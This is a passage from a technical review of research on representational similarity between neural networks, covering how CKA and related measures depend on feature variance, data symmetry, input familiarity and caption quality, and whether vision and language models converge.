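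Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove this more generally. Let $h(x)$ be a network's representation of input $x$, and let $g$ be one of the changes that make up the symmetry. A second network represents $x$ as $h(g^{-1}x)$, which is how the first represents the input before the change. On any task that respects the symmetry, both networks can achieve exactly the same average error, provided that the final readout changes accordingly. Their tables of inner products, however, agree for all inputs only if some orthogonal matrix $O(g)$ satisfies

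$$h(g^{-1}x)=O(g)\,h(x)\quad\text{for every }x$$

In other words, the change to the inputs must act as a rotation or reflection of the representations. Engineers can design networks with this property, but most networks don't have it.

The paper warns that the choice of test inputs can hide or exaggerate the difference between models. In the four-neuron example, it can even reverse which of two networks looks more like a third. Three networks have offsets of 10, 20 and 80 degrees, and the test inputs are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The networks at 10 and 80 degrees produce identical tables, because $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$ is the same for both, so their CKA is 1. The networks at 10 and 20 degrees score 0.98. When all four inputs are rotated by 10 degrees, the score for the networks at 10 and 80 degrees falls to 0.93, while the score for those at 10 and 20 degrees stays at 0.98.

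The effect shrinks quickly as the number of neurons grows. If each neuron still covers half the circle and the number of neurons *n* is a multiple of four, the similarity of two inputs can vary by at most $\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$. This limit is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and about 0.02 for sixteen. But a large network can still be affected, because training can leave it with few distinct neurons. In one simulation, 15 neurons gradually lined up in four directions. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

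Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce a single handwritten Japanese character at 180 rotation angles. The networks ended up with different offsets by chance. Pairs with larger differences in offset had lower CKA (correlation −0.91). A network's offset had no clear relation to how well it reproduced the images. This is strong evidence that the effect can arise through ordinary training, though the experiment used only one character and very simple networks.

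The evidence from standard vision models is more limited. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth tested ResNet-18, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, comparing each model's similarity table for rotated copies of a picture with the same table started from a different angle. CKA varied with the angle. They present this only as proof that the effect can exist in such models, not as an estimate of its size, and they doubt that object recognition has exact rotational symmetry. Most photographs are upright. Satellite and tissue images are better candidates for that symmetry because they usually have no natural top or bottom. The correction by Cui and colleagues can't remove the effect in general.

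### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

How well models know the inputs from training also matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* explains this with its model of shared attributes, which divides a representation into signal, bias and noise:

$$f_\theta(X)=A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M\big)+\eta$$

The signal, $Z(X)$, is a list with a one for each attribute the input $X$ has and a zero for each one it lacks. $M$ holds the network's weights for these attributes, and $\odot$ denotes multiplying each attribute by its weight. The matrix $A$ assigns each attribute a direction in the network's activations. $M$ and $A$ depend on the architecture and training, so they are sources of bias. The noise, $\eta$, is the error that remains because the network saw limited data.

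The weights in $M$ play the same role as the gains in the first calculation. If they are the same for every input, the dataset again determines how much each attribute counts. An attribute present in half of the inputs has a variance of 0.25, while one present in 2% of them has a variance of about 0.02.

Suppose each input has the same number of attributes, all with equal weight. The inner product of two inputs is then the share of attributes they have in common, plus an error from noise and from overlap between the attributes' directions. We call two inputs close if their inner product is at least 0.25. If the error is never more than 0.05, inputs that share at least 30% of their attributes are close in every network, and inputs that share less than 20% are close in none. If the error can reach 0.20, these limits move to 45% and 5%, so networks can differ on many more pairs of inputs, and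 therefore on which inputs are neighbours.

The model therefore predicts that networks will be less similar on rare or unfamiliar inputs. In standard statistics, the error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an input seen a quarter as often should have about twice the noise.

The paper tests this on common English words, because their frequency is easy to measure. It uses six language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and six text embedding models, sorts the words by frequency, and measures mutual kNN (*k* = 10) on overlapping groups of 500 words. Language models and embedding models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, and the score fell roughly linearly with the inverse square root of frequency. The trend persisted for words that every model reads as a single token, and for words that were all the same part of speech. It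 was somewhat weaker between two language models or two embedding models.

Frequent words may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how many meanings they have, so the experiment doesn't prove that noise is the cause. But the straight-line relation matches the model's prediction, and a separate analysis also supports the noise explanation. Across 435 pairs of text and image representations, similarity increased with the amount of training data used for whichever model in the pair had less.

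It is less clear whether this extends to unfamiliar images. The paper argues that models can hardly be expected to agree on inputs far outside their training data. Yet the scrambled networks that Cui and colleagues compared had a CKA of 0.99, although every image was unfamiliar to them. If networks' representations of unfamiliar images reflect how similar the pixels are, the networks' errors aren't independent and can make them look more alike. Ciernik and colleagues also found that one group of self-supervised models was most alike on satellite and tissue images, although most of those models had learned mainly from ordinary photographs. Unfamiliarity may therefore lower or raise a similarity score, depending on the layer, the measure and how the networks represent unfamiliar images.

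Unfamiliar inputs can change the ranking if they are less familiar to some models than to others, as when language models were trained on different amounts of code. The word experiment reports scores for separate pairs of models but doesn't test whether the ranking of those pairs changes.

### Which mechanisms reverse rankings

All five mechanisms can change scores. The evidence that they reverse rankings comes mainly from calculations with invented numbers or very simple models:

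| Mechanism | Can it reverse a ranking in theory? | What experiments show |
|---|---|---|
| Features vary by different amounts | Yes | No direct test found |
| Features occur together | Yes | Pairs that were roughly tied separate when the images contain an artificial clue |
| Networks inherit similarity from the pixels | Yes | Correcting for the pixels reverses two pairs on the same images; across datasets, only shifts in scores |
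| Symmetry in the data | Yes | Scores fall between networks that work equally well |
| Familiarity | Yes, if it differs between models | Scores fall for rarer words |

None of these experiments shows that a particular mechanism reverses the similarity rankings of ordinary pretrained models between two natural datasets. Ciernik and colleagues show that such rankings do change, but their 23 datasets differ in too many ways, including classification difficulty, to tell why.

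The first mechanism would be the easiest to isolate. A researcher could render images of objects whose shape and colour vary independently, with shape varying more in one set and colour varying more in another. They would measure each model's gains, or how strongly it responds to shape and to colour, on a third set. They could then use the formula to predict which pairs of models should change places in the similarity ranking, and check the prediction against the same models' CKA scores on the first two sets.

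## Are better-performing models more alike on every dataset?

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models become more alike as they become more capable. If this happens because they all model the same world, the relation between performance and similarity should appear on any images used to compare them. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tests a closely related question on 23 datasets and finds a strong relation on some and hardly any on others.

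### Similarity and the performance gap

Ciernik and colleagues measured each of their 64 models' performance on a dataset by training a linear classifier on the model's representations, leaving the model itself unchanged. For each category, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation vector, then picks the category with the highest total. They held back a fifth of the training images to choose the classifier's settings, retrained it on all the training images, and averaged its accuracy on separate images over three random seeds. The performance gap between two models is the absolute difference between their accuracies. For each dataset, they correlated the gaps of all model pairs with the pairs' linear CKA scores.

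A negative correlation means that models with similar accuracy tend to have similar representations. The correlation is strongly negative on the single-domain natural datasets, such as Flowers and Pets, except for SVHN (house numbers). It is weak on ImageNet-1k and varies a lot among the other multi-domain datasets. It is weak or absent on the specialised datasets, which include medical and satellite images. The categories also overlap, so knowing that a dataset is multi-domain isn't enough to predict the strength of the correlation.

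Some of these differences may come from how much the models differ on each dataset. CKA and the performance gap both vary less on the specialised datasets, and a narrow range by itself weakens a correlation.

A few unusual models can have the opposite effect. Suppose that two of the 64 models have a CKA of only 0.10 with the other 62 and trail them by 40 percentage points. Among those 62, CKA averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the performance gap averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 5, and CKA is unrelated to the gap. The correlation over all pairs is then about −0.5, entirely because of the two unusual models. Older self-supervised networks such as RotNet could have this effect on some datasets. Leaving out one model at a time would show whether they do.

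### A small gap is not high performance

The correlation doesn't directly test whether similarity rises with performance, because two equally bad models also have a performance gap of zero. In the invented cases below, two strong models have 90% accuracy and two weak ones have 50%. The middle columns give CKA scores.

| Case | Strong pair | Weak pair | Each of the four mixed pairs | Correlation of CKA with the gap |
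|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

In cases 2 and 3, the strong models are more alike than the weak ones, as the hypothesis predicts. In case 1 they aren't, even though it has the strongest correlation. The strength of the correlation therefore doesn't establish whether models converge, either on Flowers, where it is strong, or on ImageNet-1k, where it is weak. In a 2024 preprint, Ciernik and colleagues concluded that whether the hypothesis holds depends on the dataset. That may be true, but these correlations alone don't show it.

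A better test would group models by competence and average the similarity within each group, as Huh and colleagues did. Running it separately on each of the 23 datasets would require only the existing accuracies and CKA scores. Repeating it with one overall measure of competence, like the one Huh and colleagues used, would show whether the results depend on how competence is measured.

The scatter plots contain some direct evidence, because each point's colour shows the accuracy of the better model in the pair. If that accuracy is high and the accuracy gap between the two is small, both models are good. On ImageNet-1k, many such pairs have low CKA. In the preprint, Ciernik and colleagues found no such pairs on the single-domain datasets they plotted or on the three structured ones.

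If two models are both accurate on ImageNet-1k but dissimilar, then high accuracy doesn't require one particular arrangement of the images. Accurate models could still be more alike on average than inaccurate ones. The dissimilarity also doesn't show that the two models encode different information. For example, suppose shape and colour are uncorrelated features with equal variance, and one model multiplies only shape by 10 while the other multiplies only colour by 10. Their linear CKA is only 200/10,001, or about 0.02. But a linear classifier can undo the scaling by choosing different weights, so it can separate the same categories with either model (apart from a small effect of regularisation, which penalises large weights).

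### Many strategies or few

Ciernik and colleagues suggest that networks can classify the images in a dataset like ImageNet-1k successfully in many different ways. Its categories differ in shape, texture and typical surroundings, so one network might recognise a snowmobile by its outline and another partly by the snow. Flower species grow in much the same surroundings, so a network has to use the details that distinguish closely related plants. If only a few features work, successful networks will tend to share them.

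This could also explain why multi-domain datasets differ so much. The cropped Pascal VOC 2007 images and the tiny CIFAR images show little background, and Caltech-101 seems to have cleaner backgrounds than ImageNet-1k. These datasets may behave more like single-domain ones because they give models less context to use. However, Ciernik and colleagues didn't measure how much context any dataset contains. They proposed the explanation after seeing the correlations, so it still needs a test on new data.

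Two of the existing results fit poorly. SVHN involves classifying ten digits, and its images have little useful background, so it should behave like Flowers, but it doesn't. PatchCamelyon is even narrower, with only two categories of tissue, yet it belongs to the specialised group, where the relation is weak, possibly because variation on those datasets is limited.

Another possible explanation for the weak relation on ImageNet-1k is that many of the models trained on it. At least 37 of the 64 did, and Ciernik and colleagues computed CKA on images from its training set. They acknowledge that some models may have learned features that work well on ImageNet but not elsewhere, and that this could add to the effect. An equally varied set of photographs that none of the models had seen would help to separate this explanation from the one based on context. If context matters most, the relation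 should be weak there too.

### Do hard tasks leave fewer solutions?

In 2024, Cao and Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions and that those solutions are more alike. The result for ImageNet-1k seems to conflict with this. Accurate models can differ more on ImageNet-1k than on flower species, even though telling 1,000 categories apart sounds harder than telling flower species apart.

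The conflict depends on what "hard" means. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) define it by the number of units a network must use. A unit counts as used if the inputs push it across the threshold of its activation function and the next layer responds to the result. The difficulty of a task at layer $\ell$, written $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$, is the smallest number of used units with which a network of a given architecture can reduce its error to $\varepsilon$. By this definition, a task with many categories could still be fairly easy if a few cues are enough to solve it.

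Their first theorem connects two kinds of alignment. Two layers are weakly aligned if an affine map, meaning a linear transformation plus a constant shift, turns one network's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if individual units match, apart from their scale. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if networks *A* and *B* are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, the used units at the earlier layer must match one to one. The share of *A*'s units that have a match is therefore at least

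$$\frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}$$

where $d_\ell$ is the number of units in *A*'s layer. If the task forces a layer of 400 units to use 300 of them, at least 75% have a match. The proof is easiest to picture for ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Each used unit puts a kink in the network's response at the point where its input crosses zero. An affine map can't remove a kink or move it to different inputs, so both networks must have their kinks in the same places.

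This still assumes that the layers are weakly aligned to begin with. A second group of theorems derives the alignment of earlier layers from that of the last one compared, working backward one layer at a time. If the final match is only approximate, with an error of $e_s$ at layer $s$, the share of units at an earlier layer $r$ that match with accuracy $\theta$ is at least

$$1-\frac{e_s^2\prod_{\ell=r}^{s-1}L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2d_r}$$

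Here $L_\ell$ limits how much the error can grow in one step backward. Suppose there are five steps with $L_\ell = 2$ at each, the layer has 1,000 units, and $\theta = 0.9$. A final error of 0.05 then guarantees that at least 74% of the units match. An error of 0.1 gives no guarantee because the formula falls below zero.

The backward theorems need further assumptions:

- **The networks are minimal.** Each layer contains no redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi argue that modern networks probably use a good share of the units in each layer, since larger models keep improving, but they propose pruning experiments to measure it.
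- **Training avoids the exceptions.** The proof fails for some combinations of weights. These make up a vanishingly small part of all possible combinations, but training doesn't choose weights at random and could favour them. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this and leave the question open.
- **Errors stay under control.** The approximate version also requires that no step backward amplifies small errors without limit.

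Even if all of this holds, the theory doesn't predict high CKA for two accurate models on ImageNet-1k. Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition than alignment at the last layer, because two classifiers can each get 80% of the images right and fail on different ones. The 64 models also learned different tasks, and in many cases only a linear classifier added afterwards learned the probe dataset's categories. Yamins and Nayebi limit their claim to two solutions to the same task. They distinguish it from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which concerns different tasks in the same world, where they expect much less alignment.

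CKA can also miss the kind of alignment that the theorems guarantee, because it depends on how many copies of each feature a network contains. Suppose two networks both represent shape and colour, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. One has nine shape units and one colour unit, and the other has the reverse. An affine map can turn either representation into the other, but their linear CKA is only 18/82, or about 0.22. Yamins and Nayebi show that such differences can dominate both CKA and RSA even when two networks work equally well, and they suggest removing the redundant part before comparing.

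### Comparing answers instead of accuracies

A performance gap reduces each model's behaviour to a single number. Comparing the models' answers to individual inputs preserves more information about that behaviour. Baek and colleagues found that the ranking of classifier pairs by this kind of agreement carried over to shifted data.

Accuracy may be part of the reason. If two classifiers have accuracies *a* and *b*, they must both be right, and so agree, on at least $a+b-1$ of the inputs. That is 80% of the inputs if both are 90% accurate, and zero if both are 50% accurate. Classifiers that are accurate on a labelled dataset must therefore give similar answers on it, and if the same classifiers remain the best when the data shifts, the ranking by agreement will tend to persist. Their representations can still differ, as the shape and colour examples show.

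In *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) trained groups of ten models that differ only in their random seed, so neither the objective nor the architecture can explain the differences between them. For each group, they correlated representational similarity with the difference in accuracy and with the difference in the probabilities that the models assign to each category. The table gives some of their results for a graph network (GraphSAGE on Flickr), a language model (BERT on film reviews) and an image classifier (ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet categories). Positive values mean that models with more similar representations also behave more similarly.

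| Measure | Accuracy: graph | Accuracy: text | Accuracy: images | Probabilities: graph | Probabilities: text | Probabilities: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| RSA | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Jaccard | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

In eight of the nine comparisons, all except CKA on images, similarity follows the probabilities more closely than it follows accuracy. Models that differ only in their seed usually have nearly the same accuracy, so there is little difference in accuracy for a similarity measure to predict. Even so, Klabunde and colleagues found no measure that does best in every test and domain. The closer relation with probabilities suggests that Ciernik and colleagues might find a more consistent relation across their datasets if they compared individual predictions instead of using the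 performance gap.

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared the behavioural and representational similarity of 19 vision models on 20 datasets. Some datasets had altered ImageNet pictures, such as silhouettes, and others had new tasks, such as recognising flowers. To measure behavioural similarity, they trained linear classifiers on the models' representations and compared the classifiers' probabilities, typical confusions and errors on individual images. They then correlated this with representational similarity on each dataset. The average correlation was 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.70 for Procrustes distance and only 0.30 for linear predictivity, which measures how well a regression on one model's activations predicts the other's.

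So models that look alike under CKA tend to behave alike, at least on average over these datasets. But the result depends partly on the choice of models. Some of the 19 were untrained copies of AlexNet, ResNet, ViT and Swin. If there was one copy of each, 66 of the 171 pairs contain an untrained network. Bo and colleagues found that Procrustes distance separates trained from untrained networks very clearly, while linear predictivity hardly separates them. Behaviour also separates them clearly, so the difference between trained and untrained networks could account for much of the correlation.

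Yamins and Nayebi object because their theory predicts the reverse order for networks that perform well. Regression should follow behaviour more closely than CKA or RSA because it ignores redundant copies of a feature. Repeating the analysis with only the trained networks would test that prediction. It would also show how closely CKA follows behaviour among models that have all learned something, which is the comparison that matters for convergence.

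## Does vision–language convergence hold beyond the Wikipedia captions it was measured on?

Vision–language convergence holds only partly beyond the Wikipedia captions. Huh and colleagues measured both the agreement between vision and language models and its rise with better language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, too few to separate broad agreement from fine agreement. When researchers add millions of candidates, the models still agree about broad similarities between images but rarely agree on the closest matches. On some other sets of images and captions, better language models also tend to agree more with vision models, though the strength of that trend depends on the captions, the benchmark and the models compared.

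### A larger pool of neighbours

Koepke and colleagues kept those 1,024 pairs as queries but had the models search for neighbours in much larger collections, which they call galleries. One gallery held a million image–caption pairs from Wikipedia (WIT-1M), and the other held 15 million captioned web images from LAION-400M. The researchers first removed near-identical images and repeated captions, which would have given both models an easy match. The scores below are for the vision model DINOv2 and the three-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA.

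| Neighbours compared | 1,024 Wikipedia pairs | 15 million LAION pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Of each query's ten nearest neighbours, the two models share an average of 1.35 in the small gallery and about 0.08 in the large one.

Chance agreement falls even faster than the measured scores. The score of 0.135 is about 14 times chance, and 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance, so the two models clearly still have something in common. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every neighbourhood size. That is a valid objection to the claim that models converge on one representation, but the comparison with chance still supports the weaker claim that they share some structure.

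The scores fall because a small gallery often contains nothing very close to the query, so both models pick the same rough match. A larger gallery contains closer matches, and the two models may pick different ones. For a photograph of a car, the vision model may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. In DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rises from 0.799 in the small Wikipedia gallery to 0.906 in the large one.

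Koepke and colleagues compared models of the same modality to check whether any two models would disagree in such a crowded gallery. Pairs such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger galleries. Two sizes of one language model are an easy comparison, but DINOv2 and CLIP had different training objectives and data, so crowding alone doesn't explain the collapse in agreement between vision and language models.

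Poor captions don't explain the fall in scores either. Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write new descriptions, averaging 478 words, for nearly all of the million Wikipedia images. Scores were higher with these descriptions but still fell as the gallery grew. They also fell when the researchers reselected the best pair of layers at each gallery size, and when they used other vision and language models.

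However, agreement stays about the same at every gallery size when *k* is always 1% of the gallery, for example 10,000 neighbours among a million. The original experiment used nearly the same proportion, ten neighbours out of 1,024, so its result holds in larger galleries if we read it as a claim about the nearest 1%.

The trend with capability also depends on *k*. In the million-pair gallery, stronger language models no longer agree more with DINOv2 when *k* is 10, but they do when *k* is 10,000. The missing trend at *k* = 10 is somewhat weaker evidence than the fall in the scores, because scores near zero leave little room for models to differ.

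All of these comparisons use the same 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries. They show the effect of surrounding those queries with more items, but not whether other kinds of queries would give the same result.

### What the two modalities share

To examine broad and fine structure more closely, Koepke and colleagues used the ImageNet validation set, whose images have category labels, with captions of several lengths written by Gemini. They compared the agreement between vision and language models with the agreement between two vision models. Vision–language agreement was 83–92% of the vision–vision level when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA.

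CKA and RSA differ so much because a few high-variance directions dominate CKA. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, three directions account for 80% of its weight. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the top three directions of each model, RSA between the two was 0.75. Restoring the other directions lowered RSA to 0.55 but lowered CKA by only 0.01. For two models of the same modality, restoring them lowered both measures by at most 0.02. The weaker directions therefore contain structure that is shared within a modality but not across modalities.

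Longer captions increased agreement up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, after which it levelled off below the vision–vision level. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities share broad categories but organise the details differently. This fits less well with their finding that vision–language RSA within single ImageNet categories reached 77–85% of the vision–vision level, a higher share than across all images. Vision models may agree less with one another within a category, which would make that level easier to approach. But when Koepke and colleagues replaced each category's images with their average, restoring the weaker directions lowered agreement by only 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.10 to 0.25 for individual images across twelve language models. That supports their view that much of the disagreement is within categories.

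### Several captions for one picture

The original test pairs each image with one caption, although any picture has many possible descriptions. Koepke and colleagues relaxed this one-to-one pairing using CycleReward, a dataset with eleven generated captions for each real image and twelve generated images for each text prompt. Mutual kNN with ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images per prompt, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions per image.

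This drop is weak evidence about convergence. Once a prompt has twelve images, each image's nearest neighbours are mostly the other eleven. The language model receives only one prompt, so its neighbours have to be other prompts, and the two lists can hardly match, however similar the models are. On the same data, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as the number of images increased, and between 0.47 and 0.50 as the number of captions did. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the drop as a limitation of the score. This limitation also complicates comparisons between datasets, because a dataset with many near-duplicates in one modality will score lower than one without them.

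Koepke and colleagues also extended the test to 100,000 captioned videos and 100,000 captioned sound recordings. Agreement again fell as the dataset grew when they compared a fixed number of neighbours, but stayed stable when they compared a fixed proportion. Stronger language models agreed only slightly more with the video model, and no more with the audio model. These comparisons between models used about a thousand items, which is enough to show a clear trend for images. Koepke and colleagues suggest that the audio captions may be too short to reveal a trend, and they tested fewer models here than for images.

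### Newer language models

If convergence continues, language models released since the original study should agree with vision models even more. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the original 1,024 pairs with 19 language models from the first study and 36 newer ones. For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line that predicts alignment from the older models' performance, then applied it to the newer models. They measured the fit with

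$$R^2_{\text{new}}=1-\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

where $a_i$ is a newer model's alignment with DINOv2, $\hat a_i$ is the line's prediction and $\bar a$ is the newer models' average. A perfect prediction gives 1. A negative value means that the line predicts worse than the average would. The table gives averages over four sizes of DINOv2.

| Benchmark | What it tests | $R^2$, older models | $R^2$, newer models |
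|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | mathematics problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The old trend partly continues on the first two benchmarks and fails on the other four. When similarity is measured with RSA or CKA instead of mutual kNN, the trend fails on all six. Newer models without further training for conversation or reasoning also depart from the trend, so that training isn't the cause.

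Alignment can still be rising when $R^2$ is negative. If the line predicts 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 for three newer models that actually score 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17, $R^2$ is −23, even though alignment rises steadily with performance. Koepke and colleagues provide better evidence for a plateau by fitting curves to all 55 models without assuming a straight line. For RSA and CKA, these curves flatten over the range of the newer models. Under mutual kNN, newer models that outperform the best older one on the reasoning benchmarks don't have higher alignment scores than it does.

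At least two explanations for a plateau are compatible with the hypothesis. First, the vision model may be the limit, since Koepke and colleagues improved only the language side. They found the plateau with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they leave open what would happen if both sides improved together. Second, benchmark scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with images. If developers train their models on more mathematics, GSM8K scores will go up, but the models may represent a caption about a town hall as before.

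### Cleaner captions

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are good enough. They compared 21 language models, from BLOOMZ to recent Qwen models, with the vision model DINOv3. Besides the Wikipedia pairs, they used CC3M, which here pairs web images with short machine-written captions, and DOCCI, which has long, detailed captions written by people. For each of these two datasets, they drew 1,024 pairs five times and averaged the scores, always using ten neighbours.

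They then correlated each language model's alignment with its accuracy on MMLU. The intervals in the table, which are not theirs, come from the usual approximation, which converts *r* to $\operatorname{artanh}(r)$, adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{21-3}$, and converts both results back.

| Images and captions | Correlation with MMLU | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 0.26 | −0.19 to 0.62 |
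| WIT-1024 | 0.46 | 0.04 to 0.74 |
| DOCCI, captions cut to a tenth | 0.59 | 0.21 to 0.81 |
| DOCCI, full captions | 0.66 | 0.32 to 0.85 |

The correlation is very probably positive on DOCCI, but on CC3M it could be anywhere from slightly negative to fairly strongly positive. Any value between 0.32 and 0.62 lies within all four intervals, so the true correlation could be about 0.5 on every dataset. The uncertainty is probably wider than these intervals, because the 21 models belong to a few families and aren't independent.

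However, overlapping intervals don't settle whether the datasets differ, because the same 21 models produced every correlation. A proper comparison also depends on how strongly the models' alignment scores on one dataset correlate with their scores on the other. This correlation is the similarity consistency for pairs that include DINOv3, which Herbst and colleagues don't report. Under Williams's test, a standard test for correlations that share a variable, the gap between DOCCI and CC3M would be significant at the 5% level if the two sets of scores correlate at about 0.45 or more. The smaller gap between DOCCI and WIT-1024 would require a correlation of at least about 0.85.

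On DOCCI, alignment correlates with accuracy on ARC Challenge (0.73) but not significantly with accuracy on GSM8K. Herbst and colleagues suggest that science and general-knowledge questions draw on facts about the world that images also reflect, while arithmetic relies on such facts much less.

Wider and deeper models can also get higher similarity scores by chance alone, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. When Herbst and colleagues applied Gröger et al.'s correction, the DOCCI correlation with MMLU remained 0.66.

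### Do the two studies disagree?

The papers by Herbst and colleagues and by Koepke and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On WIT-1024, both find at most a moderate relation between MMLU scores and alignment once newer models are included. Both also find that models of different modalities agree much less than models of the same modality. Herbst and colleagues compare ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so their DOCCI result concerns broad agreement, which Koepke and colleagues also find.

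The studies also differ in how they assess newer models. Koepke and colleagues ask whether the newer models continue the older ones' trend. Herbst and colleagues compute one correlation across older and newer models, which can be high even if the trend has ended. Suppose five older models have MMLU scores of 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 and alignments of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18. Five newer models score 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, and all have an alignment of 0.18. The correlation across all ten models is 0.94, even though alignment doesn't rise among the newer ones.

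On DOCCI, better language models tend to align more with DINOv3 across the full range from weak to strong. Testing whether this holds among the strongest models requires computing the correlation for those models alone, or comparing the newer models with the older models' trend line on DOCCI. If the newer models followed that line, the plateau on Wikipedia would look like a result of its captions or images. If they fell below it on DOCCI too, the plateau would be more general.

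### Captions or images?

The shortened DOCCI captions test the effect of caption length while keeping the images the same. Herbst and colleagues had a language model summarise each caption, keeping the main subjects and dropping secondary details. Alignment scores fell, but the correlation with MMLU fell only from 0.66 to 0.59. The captions were sometimes shortened less than their label suggests, and in the published example the "10%" version has 35 words, compared with about 175 in the original. Even so, length doesn't appear to be the main reason for the weaker trends on CC3M and WIT-1024.

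Herbst and colleagues conclude that captions need to be clean and informative. But DOCCI differs from the other two datasets in its images as well as its captions, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Wikipedia images include emblems and buildings that a caption may name without describing. In the large Wikipedia collection that Koepke and colleagues cleaned, the most common captions were "coat of arms" (2,716 occurrences) and "Town hall" (2,361).

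Some independent evidence suggests that the Wikipedia captions are a problem. Koepke and colleagues measured an RSA of 0.75 between two language models from different families on the original captions of the 1,024 images, and 0.92 or more between language models on Gemini's descriptions of the same images. If language models represent the captions differently from one another, they can't all match a vision model. As Gemini's descriptions got longer, vision–language RSA on these images rose from 0.48 to 0.64. These results show that captions affect the scores, but not that they affect the trend with capability.

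The CC3M result is harder to attribute to captions. The CC3M captions and the DOCCI summaries are both short and machine-written, yet the correlation is 0.26 for CC3M and 0.59 for the DOCCI summaries. The CC3M captions may be worse descriptions, or CC3M's images may be less suitable for revealing a trend, for example because few of them have close neighbours that differ in ways a caption would mention.

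Swapping the caption styles would separate these explanations. One could give the 1,024 Wikipedia images detailed descriptions, give the DOCCI images brief captions in the style of Wikipedia, and measure the trend again with the same 21 models. If captions are responsible, the stronger trend should move to the Wikipedia images, but if it stays with the DOCCI images, their content matters more. The first half of the experiment would take little work, since Koepke and colleagues have already generated descriptions for the Wikipedia images.

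### Medical scans

Radiology reports are a harder test for shared structure than captions of everyday photographs, because a report describes a few clinically important details of a scan and leaves out most of the rest, while captions mostly name things that anyone can see. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, tried to match images with texts without giving the method any correct pairs. The method searches for the transformation that best fits the image vectors onto the text vectors, which can only work if both models arrange their inputs similarly.

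Sun and colleagues measured success by the share of candidates that end up closer to an item than its true partner is, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On COCO, which pairs everyday photographs with short captions written by people, the share was 0.012. On 3D chest CT scans, all 56 combinations of image and text models they tried stayed near chance, between 0.440 and 0.536. The method also failed on chest X-rays and environmental sounds. More surprisingly, it failed on Flickr30k, another collection of captioned natural images, so success on COCO doesn't carry over reliably even to similar material.

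The models share information about the CT scans, since a suitable weighted sum of the image features correlates at 0.87 with a weighted sum of the report features. But the directions that the two modalities share account for only 0.5% to 10.5% of the variance in the image vectors, depending on the models. Sun and colleagues show that these directions contribute the same small share to the expected squared distance between two scans. The distances therefore depend mostly on everything else that varies from scan to scan, which is the same effect that variance has on CKA, here in a comparison between modalities.

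To confirm the cause, they stretched the shared directions eightfold, which multiplies their variance by 64. Directions that started with 8% of the variance would then have about 85%. The correlations stayed the same, but matching now worked on all four datasets where it had failed, after a further step corrected mirrored maps. On COCO, shrinking the shared directions to a quarter of their original scale made matching fail.

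A small number of correct pairs also solves the problem. Sun and colleagues used 200 pairs of scans and reports to fit a regression from image vectors to text vectors, then used a classifier trained only on reports to detect 18 kinds of finding. On average, it ranked a scan with a given finding above one without it 75.4% of the time, compared with 73.3% for CT-CLIP, a model trained on scans and reports from about 20,000 patients.

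On CT scans, independently trained models can encode much of the same medical information and still arrange the scans and reports very differently. This counts against the idea that they share one overall geometry, but it doesn't test whether more capable models come closer to sharing one. Matching without pairs is also a stricter test than mutual kNN, so mutual kNN could still exceed chance on the same scans.

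### Galaxies

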